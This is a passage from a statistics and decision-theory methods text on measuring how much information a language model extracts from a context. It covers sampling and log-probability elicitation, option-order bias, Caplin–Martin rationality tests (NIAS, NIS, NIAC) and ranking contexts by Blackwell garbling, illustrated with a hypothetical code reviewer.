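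A further difficulty is that the probabilities at the reply's first token describe a verdict given without reasoning, and the model may reach a different verdict after reasoning. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, read first-token probabilities from five models with reasoning switched off, and list this as a limitation. If the model does reason first, the probabilities at its verdict depend on that particular chain of reasoning. When the chain ends with "so this change should be blocked", the next token is nearly certain, and all the variation that matters is between chains. The experimenter then has to sample whole replies, and log-probabilities barely reduce the number needed.

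When answers are several tokens long, the first token may not distinguish between actions. For example, "request review" and "request changes" may both begin with the same token. Sun and Zhang extend their definition to the shortest opening sequence that identifies one alternative. Giving each action a one-token label is easier, but labels introduce their own bias.

Providers can also withdraw access to log-probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, report that OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token log-probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Services that do return log-probabilities may return only a few. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, got probabilities for only the top five tokens from the models they reached through an interface,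 and set the rest to zero. This made little difference in their tasks, where the top five probabilities added up to nearly 1, but a rare verdict could fall outside the top five.

Some experimenters try to save runs by asking for many samples in one reply. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a version where the model writes 30 sampled answers in a row. Gu and colleagues' experiment suggests that such answers are not equivalent to 30 separate runs. They asked eight models for a list of numbers in which 2 should appear 70% of the time and three other numbers 10% each. At each step, several models put nearly all their probability on one number, and that number changed from step to step. For Llama 3.1, the token probabilities differed from the requested ones by an average of 0.17 per number at individual steps, but by 0.08 after averaging over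 the whole list. Each number depended on those already written. Similarly, a reviewer asked for 30 verdicts on one change could write a plausible mixture that is a poor guide to how often the reviewer would block the change if asked for a single verdict.

### Asking the model for its own distribution

An experimenter can also ask the model, "If you reviewed this change 100 times, how often would you block it?" The reply is the model's forecast of its own behaviour, whereas a stated probability that the change is faulty is a belief about the state. The method needs only one call and no special access, which makes it appealing for long lists of options. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had models state a probability for each of 300 airports as a travel destination, and judged both log-probabilities and repeated single choices infeasible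 at that scale.

Much of the evidence for stated distributions comes from tasks where the aim is to predict people's answers rather than the model's own choices. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared stated and sampled distributions on nine tasks that measured how closely a model matched the answers of a human population. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human data when they stated the distribution. Models trained on behavioural data tended to do better when sampled, and one of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second by its sampled answers and last by its stated ones. A choice table should describe what the model itself does, so if the stated and sampled distributions differ, the stated one is wrong, even if it matches the human data well.

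Hu and Levy tested something closer to self-report by comparing the probability a model gave to the next word of a sentence with its answer when asked which word was likely to come next. The two measures disagreed, and the disagreement grew as the question moved further from simple word prediction. Their six models are now very old, and newer models' self-reports may be more accurate. Findings on confidence also conflict. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that found stated confidence better calibrated than sampled probabilities, one that found token probabilities better for less common questions, and one that favored agreement among samples. It then shows that the best method can depend on how one compares them, even when the answers stay the same.

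Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, asked models for probabilities before and after showing them evidence, over 4,975 problems, and read token probabilities for a subset. The general shape of the revision was similar with either method, but the estimated coefficients differed. A choice table consists of exact magnitudes, so the similarity in shape offers little reassurance here.

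Sampling is therefore the reference method. For models that answer immediately, log-probabilities can replace it if the two agree in a pilot on a few dozen items. Stated distributions are useful for finding candidate contexts with little compute, but the table used for ranking should not depend on them.

### Option order and labels

Models often favour an option because of its position or label. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models choose between actions called A and B in simple games. The models consistently preferred particular letters, which explained part of their poor play. Wasson and colleagues showed five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse, then presented the same pairs in reverse order. Each model saw six sets of pairs, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, reversing the order changed the model's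 ranking of the moral principles or its violations of a consistent ranking.

To see how this changes a choice table, suppose that with probability 0.2 the reviewer picks the first option regardless of the text, and otherwise chooses as it does under source B.

| | Faulty: block | Sound: block |
|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| "Block" listed first | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| "Merge" listed first | 0.72 | 0.16 |
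| Average of the two orders | 0.82 | 0.26 |

The tables for the two orders are incomparable in Blackwell's sense, although they describe the same model reading the same texts. A "block" verdict is stronger evidence of a fault when "merge" is listed first, and a "merge" verdict is stronger evidence of soundness when "block" is listed first. Someone who tested two contexts, each with a different order, could therefore mistake the effect of the order for a difference between the contexts.

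Averaging the two orders removes the tilt towards one verdict, but it doesn't restore the unbiased table, because the reviewer still ignores the text a fifth of the time. Averaging can also hide inconsistency. Wasson and colleagues found that Gemini's averaged choices passed a test of consistent ranking that none of its 12 separate sets of choices had passed. The experimenter should look at the table for each order before combining them.

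An experimenter can balance a two-option question by listing each action first in half the runs and, separately, giving it each label in half the runs, which makes four versions. The choice of version must not depend on the state, or the order of the options becomes a clue to the answer. If each item gets several runs anyway, using all four versions adds no runs. If the real prompt will always list "block" first, however, any tendency to favor an option because of its position will affect the reviewer's real decisions, so the experimenter should use that order for every context.

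### Refusals and answers that cannot be parsed

A model may decline to judge a change, run out of space before the verdict, or write something the sorting program can't read. Many experimenters drop such runs. Suppose the reviewer, under source B, gave these verdicts:

| | Block | Merge | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 faulty changes | 144 | 16 | 40 |
| 200 sound changes | 40 | 160 | 0 |

Without the last column, the shares are 0.90 and 0.10 for faulty changes and 0.20 and 0.80 for sound ones, the same as in the reviewer's earlier table. But the reviewer now gives no verdict on a fifth of the faulty changes. In this sample that happened only with faulty changes, so a missing verdict is strong evidence of a fault.

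Dropping runs can also make a model look far better than it is. For example, the all-or-nothing source from earlier reveals the state with probability 0.4 and otherwise gives no answer, so it looks perfect if we drop the cases with no answer.

"No verdict" should therefore be an action with its own column and its own payoff in each state. The payoff depends on what happens next. If the software holds back any change without a clear approval, "no verdict" has the same payoff as "block". Merging the two columns is then a garbling, so it can't make the table more informative. Dropping the "no verdict" column lacks this guarantee because it rescales each row by a different amount. When choices are estimated from log-probabilities, the column is dropped without any visible sign, because the probabilities are rescaled over only the listed alternatives. The experimenter therefore has to record the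 leftover probability.

An output that can't be parsed differs from a request that got no reply because the service failed. Zhou and colleagues scored a response with no usable code as a failure, since the model had produced it. But when five requests for one problem returned nothing, they removed that problem for every model and prompt, which kept the comparison balanced. Huang and colleagues repaired misnamed airports where they could and discarded the rest. That is reasonable for studying destinations, but a choice table would need a column for the discarded replies.

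The sorting program can also be wrong. In the first version of Żatuchin's study, one test relied on a field that turned out to count the word "Research" in each answer. Reading a few dozen outputs from both states and every context would catch such a mistake.

### Changes of model during the run

A provider may replace a model during the experiment. Requesting a dated version helps, though Żatuchin notes that providers can still change the number format, safety filters or routing without changing the version name. A different model can have a large effect. When Huang and colleagues switched between sizes of Llama, the stated distributions moved by 0.36 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 means identical, while changes to the prompt moved them by 0.13 to 0.33.

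How much a model update distorts the estimates depends on the order of the requests. If the experimenter runs all the faulty changes on Monday and all the sound ones on Tuesday, the effect of an update on Monday night will look like information about the state. If every batch mixes states, contexts and option orders at random, the same update affects all the entries alike and mostly adds noise. The experimenter can detect an update by repeating a small set of items in every batch. If the choice frequencies on those items shift, the experimenter should analyse the runs before and after the shift separately, or start again.

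### Intervals that resample items

Ten samples from each of 200 items give 2,000 runs, but runs on the same item are correlated. The standard error of the reviewer's merge rate is 0.023, whereas treating the runs as independent gives 0.009. The correct standard error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)r}$, here about 2.5, where $m$ is the number of samples per item and $r$ is the correlation between samples of the same item. Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems. With correct intervals, they could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard.

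The *bootstrap* avoids the mistake without a formula. It draws 200 changes with replacement from the 200 faulty ones, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and it keeps all the runs of each drawn change together. It does the same for the sound changes, then recomputes the whole table. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each entry form its interval. If every context was tested on the same changes, each repetition should use the same drawn changes for all contexts to preserve the pairing. If many changes come from the same few projects, the bootstrap should draw whole projects instead of individual changes.

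The bootstrap fails for an entry of zero, because resampling can't produce an event that isn't in the sample. Suppose none of 200 sound changes led to a missing verdict. The true rate could still be 1.5%, since at that rate a sample of 200 would contain no missing verdicts about 5% of the time. The difference between 0 and 1.5% matters for a ranking, because an outcome never observed in one state looks like proof of the other.

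NIST recommends considering a regression model with a separate difficulty for each item. Such a model often gives narrower intervals from the same data, but it relies on more assumptions about how difficulty varies, some of which can be tested with the data.

### A checklist

1. Write down the state, the actions (including "no verdict") and their payoffs before running anything.
2. Draw faulty and sound items from the same projects and periods, and give every context the same items.
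3. Fix the model version, instruction, temperature, truncation and reasoning allowance at the values that will apply in use.
4. Run two or three samples per item in a pilot, estimate $r$ separately for each state, and choose $n$ and $m$ from it.
5. If using log-probabilities, compare them with sampled choices in the pilot.
6. Balance option order and labels within each state, and keep the separate tables.
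7. Mix states and contexts in every batch, with a few items repeated throughout.
8. Read a sample of raw outputs against the program's sorting.
9. Compute intervals by resampling items or projects, and save every run with its item, order, label and time.

Some faults show up in the finished table and the runs behind it. Identical replies at a temperature of 1 suggest that the provider is returning stored answers, in which case the repeats are not independent. If reversing the options moves an entry by more than the contexts do, the effect of position is masking the effect of the text. If the "no verdict" column is much larger under the longest context, replies may be hitting a length limit. And if the reviewer still separates faulty from sound changes when the text has been replaced with that of an unrelated change, information about the state is reaching it through something other than the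 context, such as request order or a file name.

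## Testing whether the choices fit an informed decision maker

Blackwell's theorem compares what two experiments are worth to someone who makes the best use of them. A choice table shows what the reviewer did, which may not be the best use of the context. If the reviewer often blocks changes that are probably sound given what it has read, its average payoff is a poor measure of how much it learned from the context. Before ranking contexts by the reviewer's choices, the experimenter should therefore check whether those choices could have come from someone who made the best use of whatever information they had.

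### No Improving Action Switches

The economists Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin published such a check in 2015. Take all the cases in which the reviewer blocked a change, and suppose it had merged every one of them instead. If that would have raised its average payoff, the reviewer misused whatever it knew, because it could have followed the other rule without learning anything more. *No Improving Action Switches*, or NIAS, is the condition that no such switch helps. For every action $a$ that the reviewer ever takes and every other available action $b$,

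$$\sum_\theta \mu(\theta)P(a\mid\theta)\,u(a,\theta)\;\ge\;\sum_\theta \mu(\theta)P(a\mid\theta)\,u(b,\theta).$$

Here $\mu(\theta)$ is the prior probability of state $\theta$, and $P(a\mid\theta)$ is the entry in the choice table. Their product is the share of all reviews in which the state is $\theta$ and the reviewer chooses $a$. The payoff of $a$ in that state is $u(a,\theta)$. The left side is what the reviewer earned in the cases where it chose $a$, and the right side is what it would have earned in those cases by choosing $b$.

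For source B, the change with its test log, half the changes are faulty, so each share is half the table entry.

| | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Merge | 0.05 | 0.40 |

When both kinds of error are equally bad, a right verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The reviewer scores 0.45 from its blocks and would have scored 0.10 by merging those changes. It scores 0.40 from its merges and would have scored 0.05 by blocking them. The table passes the test because switching either verdict would lower the score.

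Now suppose a wrongly blocked change carries a loss of 5, a missed fault a loss of 1 and a right verdict no loss. The reviewer's blocks give an expected loss of 5 × 0.10 = 0.50, while merging the same changes would give 0.45, so the same table fails the test. Overall the reviewer loses 0.55 per change, and merging everything unread would lose only 0.50. The posterior leads to the same conclusion, because the probability of a fault when the reviewer blocks is 0.45/0.55, about 0.82, and with these losses blocking is better only above 5/6, about 0.83. The table passes as long as the loss from a wrongly blocked change is between 1/8 and 4.5 times the loss from a missed fault.

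A table passes NIAS exactly when some information, used optimally, could have produced it. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) restates this result from 2015. If the reviewer picks the best action after every signal, then blocking is at least as good as merging after each signal that leads it to block. Blocking is therefore also at least as good on average over those signals, and NIAS compares exactly these averages. Conversely, if a table passes NIAS, the revealed experiment itself can serve as the information. The reader sees the word "block" or "merge" with the probabilities in the table, and NIAS guarantees that following the word is the best response to it.

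### Reading a failure

A reviewer that ignored the costs in its prompt would produce the same table at every cost ratio, so it would fail once the ratio became extreme enough. Sampling can also cause a failure. Suppose a model's belief that a change is faulty is always 0.9 or 0.1, and correct on average, but it blocks with a probability equal to that belief. Only 82% of the changes it blocks are faulty, so it fails at a cost ratio of five to one, although a model with the same beliefs that always took the better action would pass. A lower temperature might fix this.

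The failure for source B could also be due to chance. The reviewer misses the condition by 0.05, and with 200 changes in each state and one review per change, that difference has a standard error of about 0.07. Ruling out chance at the usual 5% level in a one-sided test would take roughly 1,100 changes in each state.

A table that fails NIAS still gives a lower bound on what the model extracted, however badly the model chose. The experimenter can also correct the verdicts afterwards with a line of code that replaces each badly used action with a better one. At five to one, this changes every "block" to "merge" and raises the payoff from −0.55 to −0.50, but it also shows that the reviewer's two verdicts are worth nothing at that ratio.

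### Several decision problems under one context

NIAS applies to one decision problem at a time. To test whether the reviewer gets the same information from source B whatever is at stake, the experimenter can hold the source and the changes fixed and vary the payoffs in the prompt or the list of actions. In *Revealed Bayesian Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) describe three nested classes of models for what happens when the payoffs or actions vary.

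Under *fixed information*, the reviewer gets the same experiment from the source in every problem, and the payoffs affect only what it does after each signal. Under *fixed capacity*, it has a fixed list of possible experiments and uses the one with the highest payoff in each problem, like a doctor who has time to check for a cough or a fever but not both. Under *costly information*, each experiment has a cost, perhaps in effort or computation, and the reviewer uses the one with the highest payoff after subtracting the cost. Fixed information is fixed capacity with one experiment on the list. Fixed capacity is costly information in which experiments on the list have zero cost and all others have infinite cost. Choices that fit a narrower model therefore also fit the wider ones.

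To state the tests, let $U_d$ be the reviewer's actual average payoff in problem $d$. Let $W(d,e)$ be the best average payoff in problem $d$ for someone whose only information is the revealed experiment from problem $e$:

$$W(d,e)=\sum_a\max_b\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)P_e(a\mid\theta)\,u_d(b,\theta).$$

*No Improving Switches*, or NIS, is the test for fixed capacity. It requires

$$U_d\ge W(d,e)\quad\text{for every pair of problems, including } d=e.$$

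If the reviewer used an experiment in problem $e$, that experiment was on its list, so the reviewer could also have used it in problem $d$. When $d$ and $e$ are the same problem, the condition is NIAS.

The test for costly information is weaker, because a better experiment may have been too expensive. *No Improving Attention Cycles*, or NIAC, requires that for any list of different problems $d_1,\dots,d_n$,

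$$W(d_1,d_1)+\dots+W(d_n,d_n)\;\ge\;W(d_1,d_2)+W(d_2,d_3)+\dots+W(d_n,d_1).$$

The right side reassigns each problem's revealed experiment to the neighbouring problem. This leaves the total cost of information unchanged, so if it raised the total payoff, the original assignment can't have been the best. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014; journal version 2015) proved that choices fit the costly model exactly when they satisfy both NIAS and NIAC.

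They also construct a case that fails the test. Two states are equally likely. In the high-stakes problem, the right action earns 10 in one state and 20 in the other, and in the low-stakes problem it earns 10 in both. The chooser picks the right action two-thirds of the time when the stakes are high and three-quarters of the time when they are low. Its expected payoffs in the two problems add up to 17½, but swapping the two experiments would raise the total to 17 11/12, so no cost of information can explain why the chooser learns more when the stakes are low.

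When problems differ only in the reward for a right answer, NIS requires someone who passes NIAS to be equally accurate at every reward, while NIAC requires only that their accuracy doesn't fall as the reward rises. Caplin and colleagues applied both tests to an earlier experiment in which 52 people judged whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls on a screen were red. A right answer added 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points to their chance of winning a $40 prize. Accuracy rose from about 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest, so NIS failed and NIAC held. When people judged the size of an angle, accuracy hardly changed with the reward, and the data did not reject NIS.

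One could run the same test on the reviewer by multiplying all the payoffs in its prompt by ten. But a language model's answers also change with the wording of its instruction, so any difference in accuracy should be compared with the differences between wordings with the same payoffs.

### The test for fixed information

Fixed information requires a single experiment that explains the choices in every problem. It's enough to search among experiments whose signals are lists of recommendations, one action for each problem. A signal might recommend "block" when errors cost the same and "merge" when wrongly blocked changes cost more. If any single experiment explains the choices, an experiment of this kind does too, because one can relabel each signal with the actions it leads to. Write $X(s\mid\theta)$ for the probability of list $s$ in state $\theta$, and $s_d$ for its recommendation in problem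 $d$. The search has two requirements:

1. The recommendations reproduce every choice table, so that $P_d(a\mid\theta)$ is the sum of $X(s\mid\theta)$ over all lists with $s_d=a$.
2. After any list, following its recommendation is the best choice in every problem.

Both are linear in $X$, so a standard linear-programming solver can find such an experiment or show that none exists. Caplin and colleagues' slides from 2022 state the test in terms of posteriors. The choices pass if one can spread out the revealed posteriors of every table until they all match one common experiment, without changing their averages or making any chosen action a mistake.

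The same slides contain an example that distinguishes the three models. In a code review version of it, half the changes are faulty, and the reviewer earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In one problem the reviewer can only block or merge the change. In the other it can also refer the change to a person, which earns a payoff $m$ whether or not the change is faulty.

| Actions available | State | Block | Merge | Refer |
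|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block or merge | Faulty | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| | Sound | 0.2 | 0.8 | – |
| Block, merge or refer | Faulty | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| | Sound | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

NIAS holds in both problems if $m$ is between 0.6 and 0.8. Without referral, the reviewer earns 0.80 and would earn 0.75 with the experiment from the other problem. With referral, it earns 0.45 + 0.5$m$ and would earn 0.80 with the experiment from the other problem. NIS therefore requires $m$ to be at least 0.7, and NIAC requires it to be at least 0.6.

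Fixed information is much more restrictive. In both problems, the changes that the reviewer merges have a fault probability of 0.2, but it merges half of all changes when it can't refer them and only a quarter when it can. If the same experiment produced both tables, the reviewer must be referring some changes that it would otherwise have merged, even though their fault probability given the evidence is exactly 0.2. That is optimal only if merging and referring have the same expected value at that probability, which means $m$ = 0.8.

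| Payoff of referring | Fixed information | Fixed capacity | Costly information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 0.75 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 0.80 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### Why only fixed information gives a context one experiment

If the reviewer's information is fixed, one table of signals by state describes what the reviewer gets from source B. The experimenter can compare it with the table for source A, and the resulting ranking holds for every decision problem.

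With fixed capacity or costly information, the information the reviewer gets depends on the payoffs as well as the text. Source B then comes with a list of experiments or a schedule of costs, and a choice table shows only the experiment the reviewer used in one problem. The reviewer may use a different experiment when the costs of error change, so a ranking of B over A at equal costs would apply only to equal costs. If reading is costly, even free extra information can lower the reviewer's accuracy, as a later section explains.

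Problems with two states and two actions can rule out both fixed information and fixed capacity, as the experiment with the red balls did, but they can't tell those two apart. The doctor who has time for one check is an example. She checks for a cough when deciding about the Covid drug and for a fever when deciding about the flu drug, and the payoffs for a right and a wrong prescription are the same for both drugs. Her information changes with the problem, but her choices are identical to those of a doctor who always sees the following three-valued signal.

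| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Flu | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The second doctor gives the Covid drug after signal 1 or 2, which covers 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, as the cough does. She gives the flu drug after signal 2 or 3, which matches the fever. With two states and two actions, some single experiment always explains tables that pass NIS.

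Adding a third action can distinguish the two doctors. Suppose each doctor can prescribe either drug or refer the patient, and a referral is worth 10 in either state. The doctor with the three-valued signal refers her patients after signal 2 and averages 17. The doctor with one check can't tell which patients those are and averages at most 15. An experimenter who wants one experiment per context should therefore include at least one problem with a third action, such as referring the change to a person for a stated payoff.

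### Tests on image classifiers and language models

Researchers have run these tests on machines, though mostly on image classifiers. *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2021) examined 200 convolutional neural networks of five designs, which sorted CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, into ten categories. The state was the true category and the action was the predicted one. The researchers compared networks at different stages of training and treated each as a decision maker with its own payoffs. Since they didn't know those payoffs, they searched for payoffs and information costs that would satisfy NIAS and NIAC. They found some, and report that the networks' choices satisfied the conditions by a large margin.

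That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test is easy to pass when the payoffs are chosen afterwards. Suppose that whenever a network picks a category, that category is more likely than any other to be the true one. A positive payoff for right answers and zero for wrong ones then satisfies NIAS. Making the payoffs larger for more accurate networks satisfies NIAC as well. Any collection of reasonably competent classifiers can therefore pass. The researchers also used their fitted model to predict how well networks would classify images after training under other conditions, and they report an accuracy above 94%. This is a more demanding check, but a smooth curve drawn through the results of similar networks might predict just as accurately.

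Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, avoided the problem by setting the payoffs themselves. They trained CheXNeXt, a 2018 network that looks for disease in chest X-rays, to detect pneumonia in 112,120 images, about 1.3% of which were labelled as pneumonia. Training minimises a *loss*, a penalty for wrong predictions, and the researchers set the share of the weight in that loss that fell on pneumonia cases to 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99. For each weight, they trained the network 400 times and averaged the predictions.

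The network's action is a confidence score between 0 and 1. If its belief that a patient has pneumonia is $\gamma$ and the weight is $\beta$, the score that minimises expected loss is

$$\frac{\beta\gamma}{\beta\gamma+(1-\beta)(1-\gamma)}.$$

At a weight of 0.99, a network that gives pneumonia a probability of 1% should output a score of 0.5. The researchers sorted the scores into ten groups and compared each group's average with its actual rate of pneumonia. The points lay close to the formula at all three weights, so the scores were consistent with NIAS but can't be read as probabilities.

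The network did not pass NIS. The table gives the expected loss under each weight, in hundredths, for networks trained with each of the three weights. Lower is better. The researchers adjusted the scores to suit each loss.

| Loss used for scoring | Trained with 0.7 | Trained with 0.9 | Trained with 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| Weight 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
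| Weight 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

Training with a weight of 0.7 gave the lowest loss in every row, even in rows scored with a different weight. The data reject NIS with a p-value of 0.001, although the largest gain from switching is only about 0.4% of the loss. The data also reject fixed information, since it is a special case of fixed capacity.

NIAC held in the estimates, but by a margin too small to see in the rounded figures, and it held in only 53% of bootstrap samples. Caplin and colleagues defend the test by noting that any other assignment of the three learned experiments to the three losses would have failed it. They conclude that the network behaves as if learning were costly, but they don't claim that these costs correspond to computing time or anything else measurable. These results are much stronger evidence against fixed capacity than for costly learning.

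The experiment also differs from the reviewer's situation because it trained a new network for each loss, whereas a language model in use keeps the same weights and gets the payoffs from its prompt. The language model's information might depend on the payoffs much less, or in a different way.

For language models, the main evidence comes from Jain and Krishnamurthy, who applied NIAS and NIAC to agents that classify hate speech and judge the quality of products. They report that an individual agent meets the conditions for costly information. Some of their agents combine a language model, which reduces the text to a few features, with a separate program that updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the best action. An agent like that should pass NIAS by design if the program has the right probabilities. They also tested an ordinary language model on hate speech, but reconstructed its payoffs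 from its choices, which makes a pass easier, as with the image classifiers. The models came from the LLaMA, Mistral and ChatGPT families and date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently. (The next section discusses a hate-speech study of the more recent GPT-5.2.)

It therefore remains an open question whether a language model gets the same experiment from a context when the stated payoffs change. The experimenter has to test this for the model and contexts being studied.

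### How much a pass is worth

Many poor choice tables pass NIAS. When the two states are equally likely and both errors are equally bad, NIAS requires only that the reviewer block faulty changes at least as often as sound ones. A reviewer that blocks 51% of faulty changes and 50% of sound ones passes, and so does one that flips a coin. Half of all tables with the two blocking rates drawn at random between 0 and 1 would pass. When blocking a sound change is five times as bad as missing a fault, the reviewer must block faulty changes at least five times as often as sound ones, and only a tenth of the random tables would pass.

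The experimenter can use this to make the test stricter. The position-biased reviewer from the previous section blocks 82% of faulty changes and 26% of sound ones, averaged over the two option orders. If wrongly blocking a change is as bad as missing a fault, the reviewer's table passes. If it is four times as bad, the same table fails, while the table without position bias still passes. A good set of decision problems includes some where blocking is only just the better choice and some where merging is only just better.

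Passing NIAS also reveals little about how the model works. Caplin and colleagues describe their approach to the X-ray network as modelling it "as if", not "as is". A reviewer that blocked every change whose log contained the word "failed" could pass without representing a probability anywhere. A pass also doesn't mean that the model extracted most of the information in the text. The test takes the information the model extracted as given, however little it is, so a reviewer passes even if it reaches the right verdict only six times in ten from a log that shows conclusively which verdict is right.

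NIAS also can't detect some kinds of misuse, because it tests only the effect of switching every case of an action at once. Some of the reviewer's blocks may be well founded and others foolish, and the good ones can outweigh the bad ones in the average. However, the experimenter can see the texts and apply NIAS separately to groups of items that differ in some feature also available to the model.

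Suppose that under source B the log shows a failed test for 85% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones, and that the reviewer blocks all of these changes. Overall, the reviewer blocks 90% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones, so it must also block some changes with clean logs: 5% of all faulty changes and 10% of all sound ones. Among these additional blocks, sound changes outnumber faulty ones by two to one. If both kinds of error count equally, the full table passes NIAS, but the table for clean logs fails because merging every change with a clean log would raise the reviewer's average payoff from 0.85 to 0.875.

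## Ranking two contexts from the model's choices

The code reviewer's choice tables for sources A, B and C all pass NIAS when the two kinds of error are equally bad. The reviewer could therefore have produced each table by making the best use of some information. To find out which source gave the reviewer more information, the experimenter treats each table as an experiment in Blackwell's sense, with the reviewer's verdict as the signal.

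### The revealed experiment is a lower bound

In *Framing, Information, and Welfare*, Caplin and Martin (2020) call a choice table read this way the *revealed experiment*. It ranks no higher than the information the model extracted (see the first section).

To prove this, let $E(s\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the model extracts signal $s$ in state $\theta$, where $s$ covers everything bearing on the state that affects its answer. Let $\sigma(a\mid s)$ be the probability that it then takes action $a$. The choice table is

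$$P(a\mid\theta)=\sum_s\sigma(a\mid s)\,E(s\mid\theta).$$

This is the formula for a garbling, with $\sigma$ as the noise table. The model has access to the state only through $s$, so $\sigma$ is the same in every state. The revealed experiment is therefore a garbling of what the model extracted, so it can't rank higher.

The proof doesn't require the model to choose well, so a reviewer that picks verdicts at random after reading the log still satisfies the formula. But $s$ includes the model's memories and any leaked clues, so the table gives a lower bound on all the information the model had, not only the information from the context.

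The table alone can't give a higher bound, because the reviewer may have had no more information than its verdicts reveal, as the previous section explained. Caplin and Martin make the same point in terms of beliefs. If the reviewer updates by Bayes' rule, the 0.82 probability of a fault after a block under source B is the average of its beliefs when it blocked. It may have believed 0.82 every time, or been nearly certain about some changes and doubtful about others.

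### Searching for a garbling

To check whether B's table ranks above A's, one looks for a noise table $M$ that turns the first into the second. The unknowns are the entries $M(b\mid a)$, the probability of replacing verdict $a$ with verdict $b$. They have to satisfy three conditions:

1. No entry is negative.
2. For each original verdict $a$, the entries add up to 1.
3. For every new verdict $b$ and every state $\theta$, $\sum_a M(b\mid a)P_B(a\mid\theta)=P_A(b\mid\theta)$.

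All of these are linear in $M$, so a linear-programming solver can find a solution or show that none exists. (Caplin and Martin supply MATLAB programs for it.) With two verdicts, pencil and paper are enough. Let $m$ be the chance of ending with "block" when B's verdict was "block", and $n$ the chance when it was "merge". Then

$$0.90m+0.10n=0.70,\qquad 0.20m+0.80n=0.30,$$

which gives $m=0.757$ and $n=0.186$. Both are valid probabilities, so B ranks above A. Anyone who has B's verdicts can reproduce A's table by changing about a quarter of the blocks to merges and about a fifth of the merges to blocks.

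| Turning one table into another | "Block" after "block" | "Block" after "merge" | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B into A | 0.757 | 0.186 | Yes |
| C into A | 0.991 | 0.264 | Yes |
| B into C | 0.679 | −0.107 | No |
| C into B | 1.409 | 0.136 | No |

B and C are incomparable. C ranks above A, but only just, since one of the chances is almost 1.

When there are more states than actions, the third condition contains more equations than there are free unknowns. Sampling error will then almost always rule out an exact solution, even if the true tables are related by a garbling. The remedy is to let each equation be off by up to some amount and ask the solver for the smallest amount that works. The same number is useful with two states. The closest that any garbling of B comes to C's table is a discrepancy of 0.068, and the closest that any garbling of C comes to B's is 0.167. (A later section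 deals with how large such a discrepancy must be before chance is an unlikely explanation.)

### The picture for two states and two actions

A graph also shows the result. Its horizontal axis is the reviewer's false-alarm rate, the share of sound changes that it blocks, and its vertical axis is the hit rate, the share of faulty changes that it blocks. Following source B's verdicts gives the point (0.20, 0.90). Someone with those verdicts could also ignore them and block nothing, which gives (0, 0), or block everything, which gives (1, 1). Choosing at random between two of these plans, with suitable probabilities, can give any point on the straight line between them. The lines from (0, 0) to B and from B to (1, 1) form B's *hit-rate curve*.

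B ranks above another table exactly when the other table's point lies on or below B's curve. (This assumes that the other reviewer blocks faulty changes at least as often as sound ones. If it doesn't, its two verdicts are swapped first.) At A's false-alarm rate of 0.30, B's curve has a hit rate of 0.91, compared with A's 0.70, so B ranks above A. At C's false-alarm rate of 0.05, B's curve has a hit rate of only 0.23, compared with C's 0.60, so B does not rank above C. C does not rank above B either, because B's hit rate is 0.90 and C's curve reaches only 0.66 at the same false-alarm rate. C does rank above A, but its curve passes only half a percentage point above A's point.

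Blackwell showed in 1953 that a description of this kind is always possible when there are two states. It uses false alarms and missed faults, which statisticians call errors of the first and second kinds. Extra actions, such as "no verdict", add corners to the curve. One draws the curve by ordering the actions by how strongly each indicates a fault and adding up their shares in that order.

Neither B nor C is a garbling of the other, so each must be better at some ratio of error losses. Let a missed fault have a loss of 1 and a wrongly blocked change a loss of $k$. The table gives the expected loss per change when someone makes the best use of the reviewer's verdicts, which may mean overruling them.

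| Cost of a wrong block | B | C | Best plan without the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.500 |

B is better when a wrong block is less than twice as bad as a missed fault, and C is better when it is more than twice as bad. When a wrong block is five times as bad, B's verdicts are useless, as the previous section showed, but C's are still useful because 92% of the changes its reviewer blocks are faulty. When a wrong block is only a quarter as bad, C's verdicts are useless because 30% of the changes its reviewer merges are faulty, so blocking every change is just as good as using the verdicts.

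The choices therefore don't preserve the order of the texts, in which C ranks above B. When using this reviewer, a team that loses the same amount from either error should leave out the discussion, but a team that loses five times as much from a wrong block should add it. If both teams had compared average payoffs with the two errors weighted equally, they would have left it out.

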